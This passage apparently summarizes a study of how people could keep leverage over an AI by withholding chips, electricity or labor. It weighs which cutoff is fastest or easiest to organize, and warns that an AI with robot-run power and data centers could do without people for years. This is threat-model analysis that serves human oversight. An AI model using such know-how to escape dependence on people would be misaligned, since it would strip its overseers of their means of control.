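| Supplying chips and spare parts | Falls by about 12% in five years |

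Refusing to supply chips would immediately affect an AI that wanted to grow, but it would be the weakest threat to one that only wanted to keep what it had. It might still be the easiest threat to organize. Mohseni shows that suppliers have leverage only if the AI can't get the same thing elsewhere, because competing suppliers undercut each other. A few companies control each step of chipmaking, while a great many can sell electricity. Cutting off electricity would therefore need the most people to cooperate, even though it would work fastest.

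Mohseni recommends monitoring how much of the labor, chips and power behind AI still requires people, as well as how capable the AI is. The estimates above suggest giving power and cooling priority over chips. If robots ran the power stations and data centers, an AI could manage without people for years, even though it might look safely dependent on them because they still made every chip.
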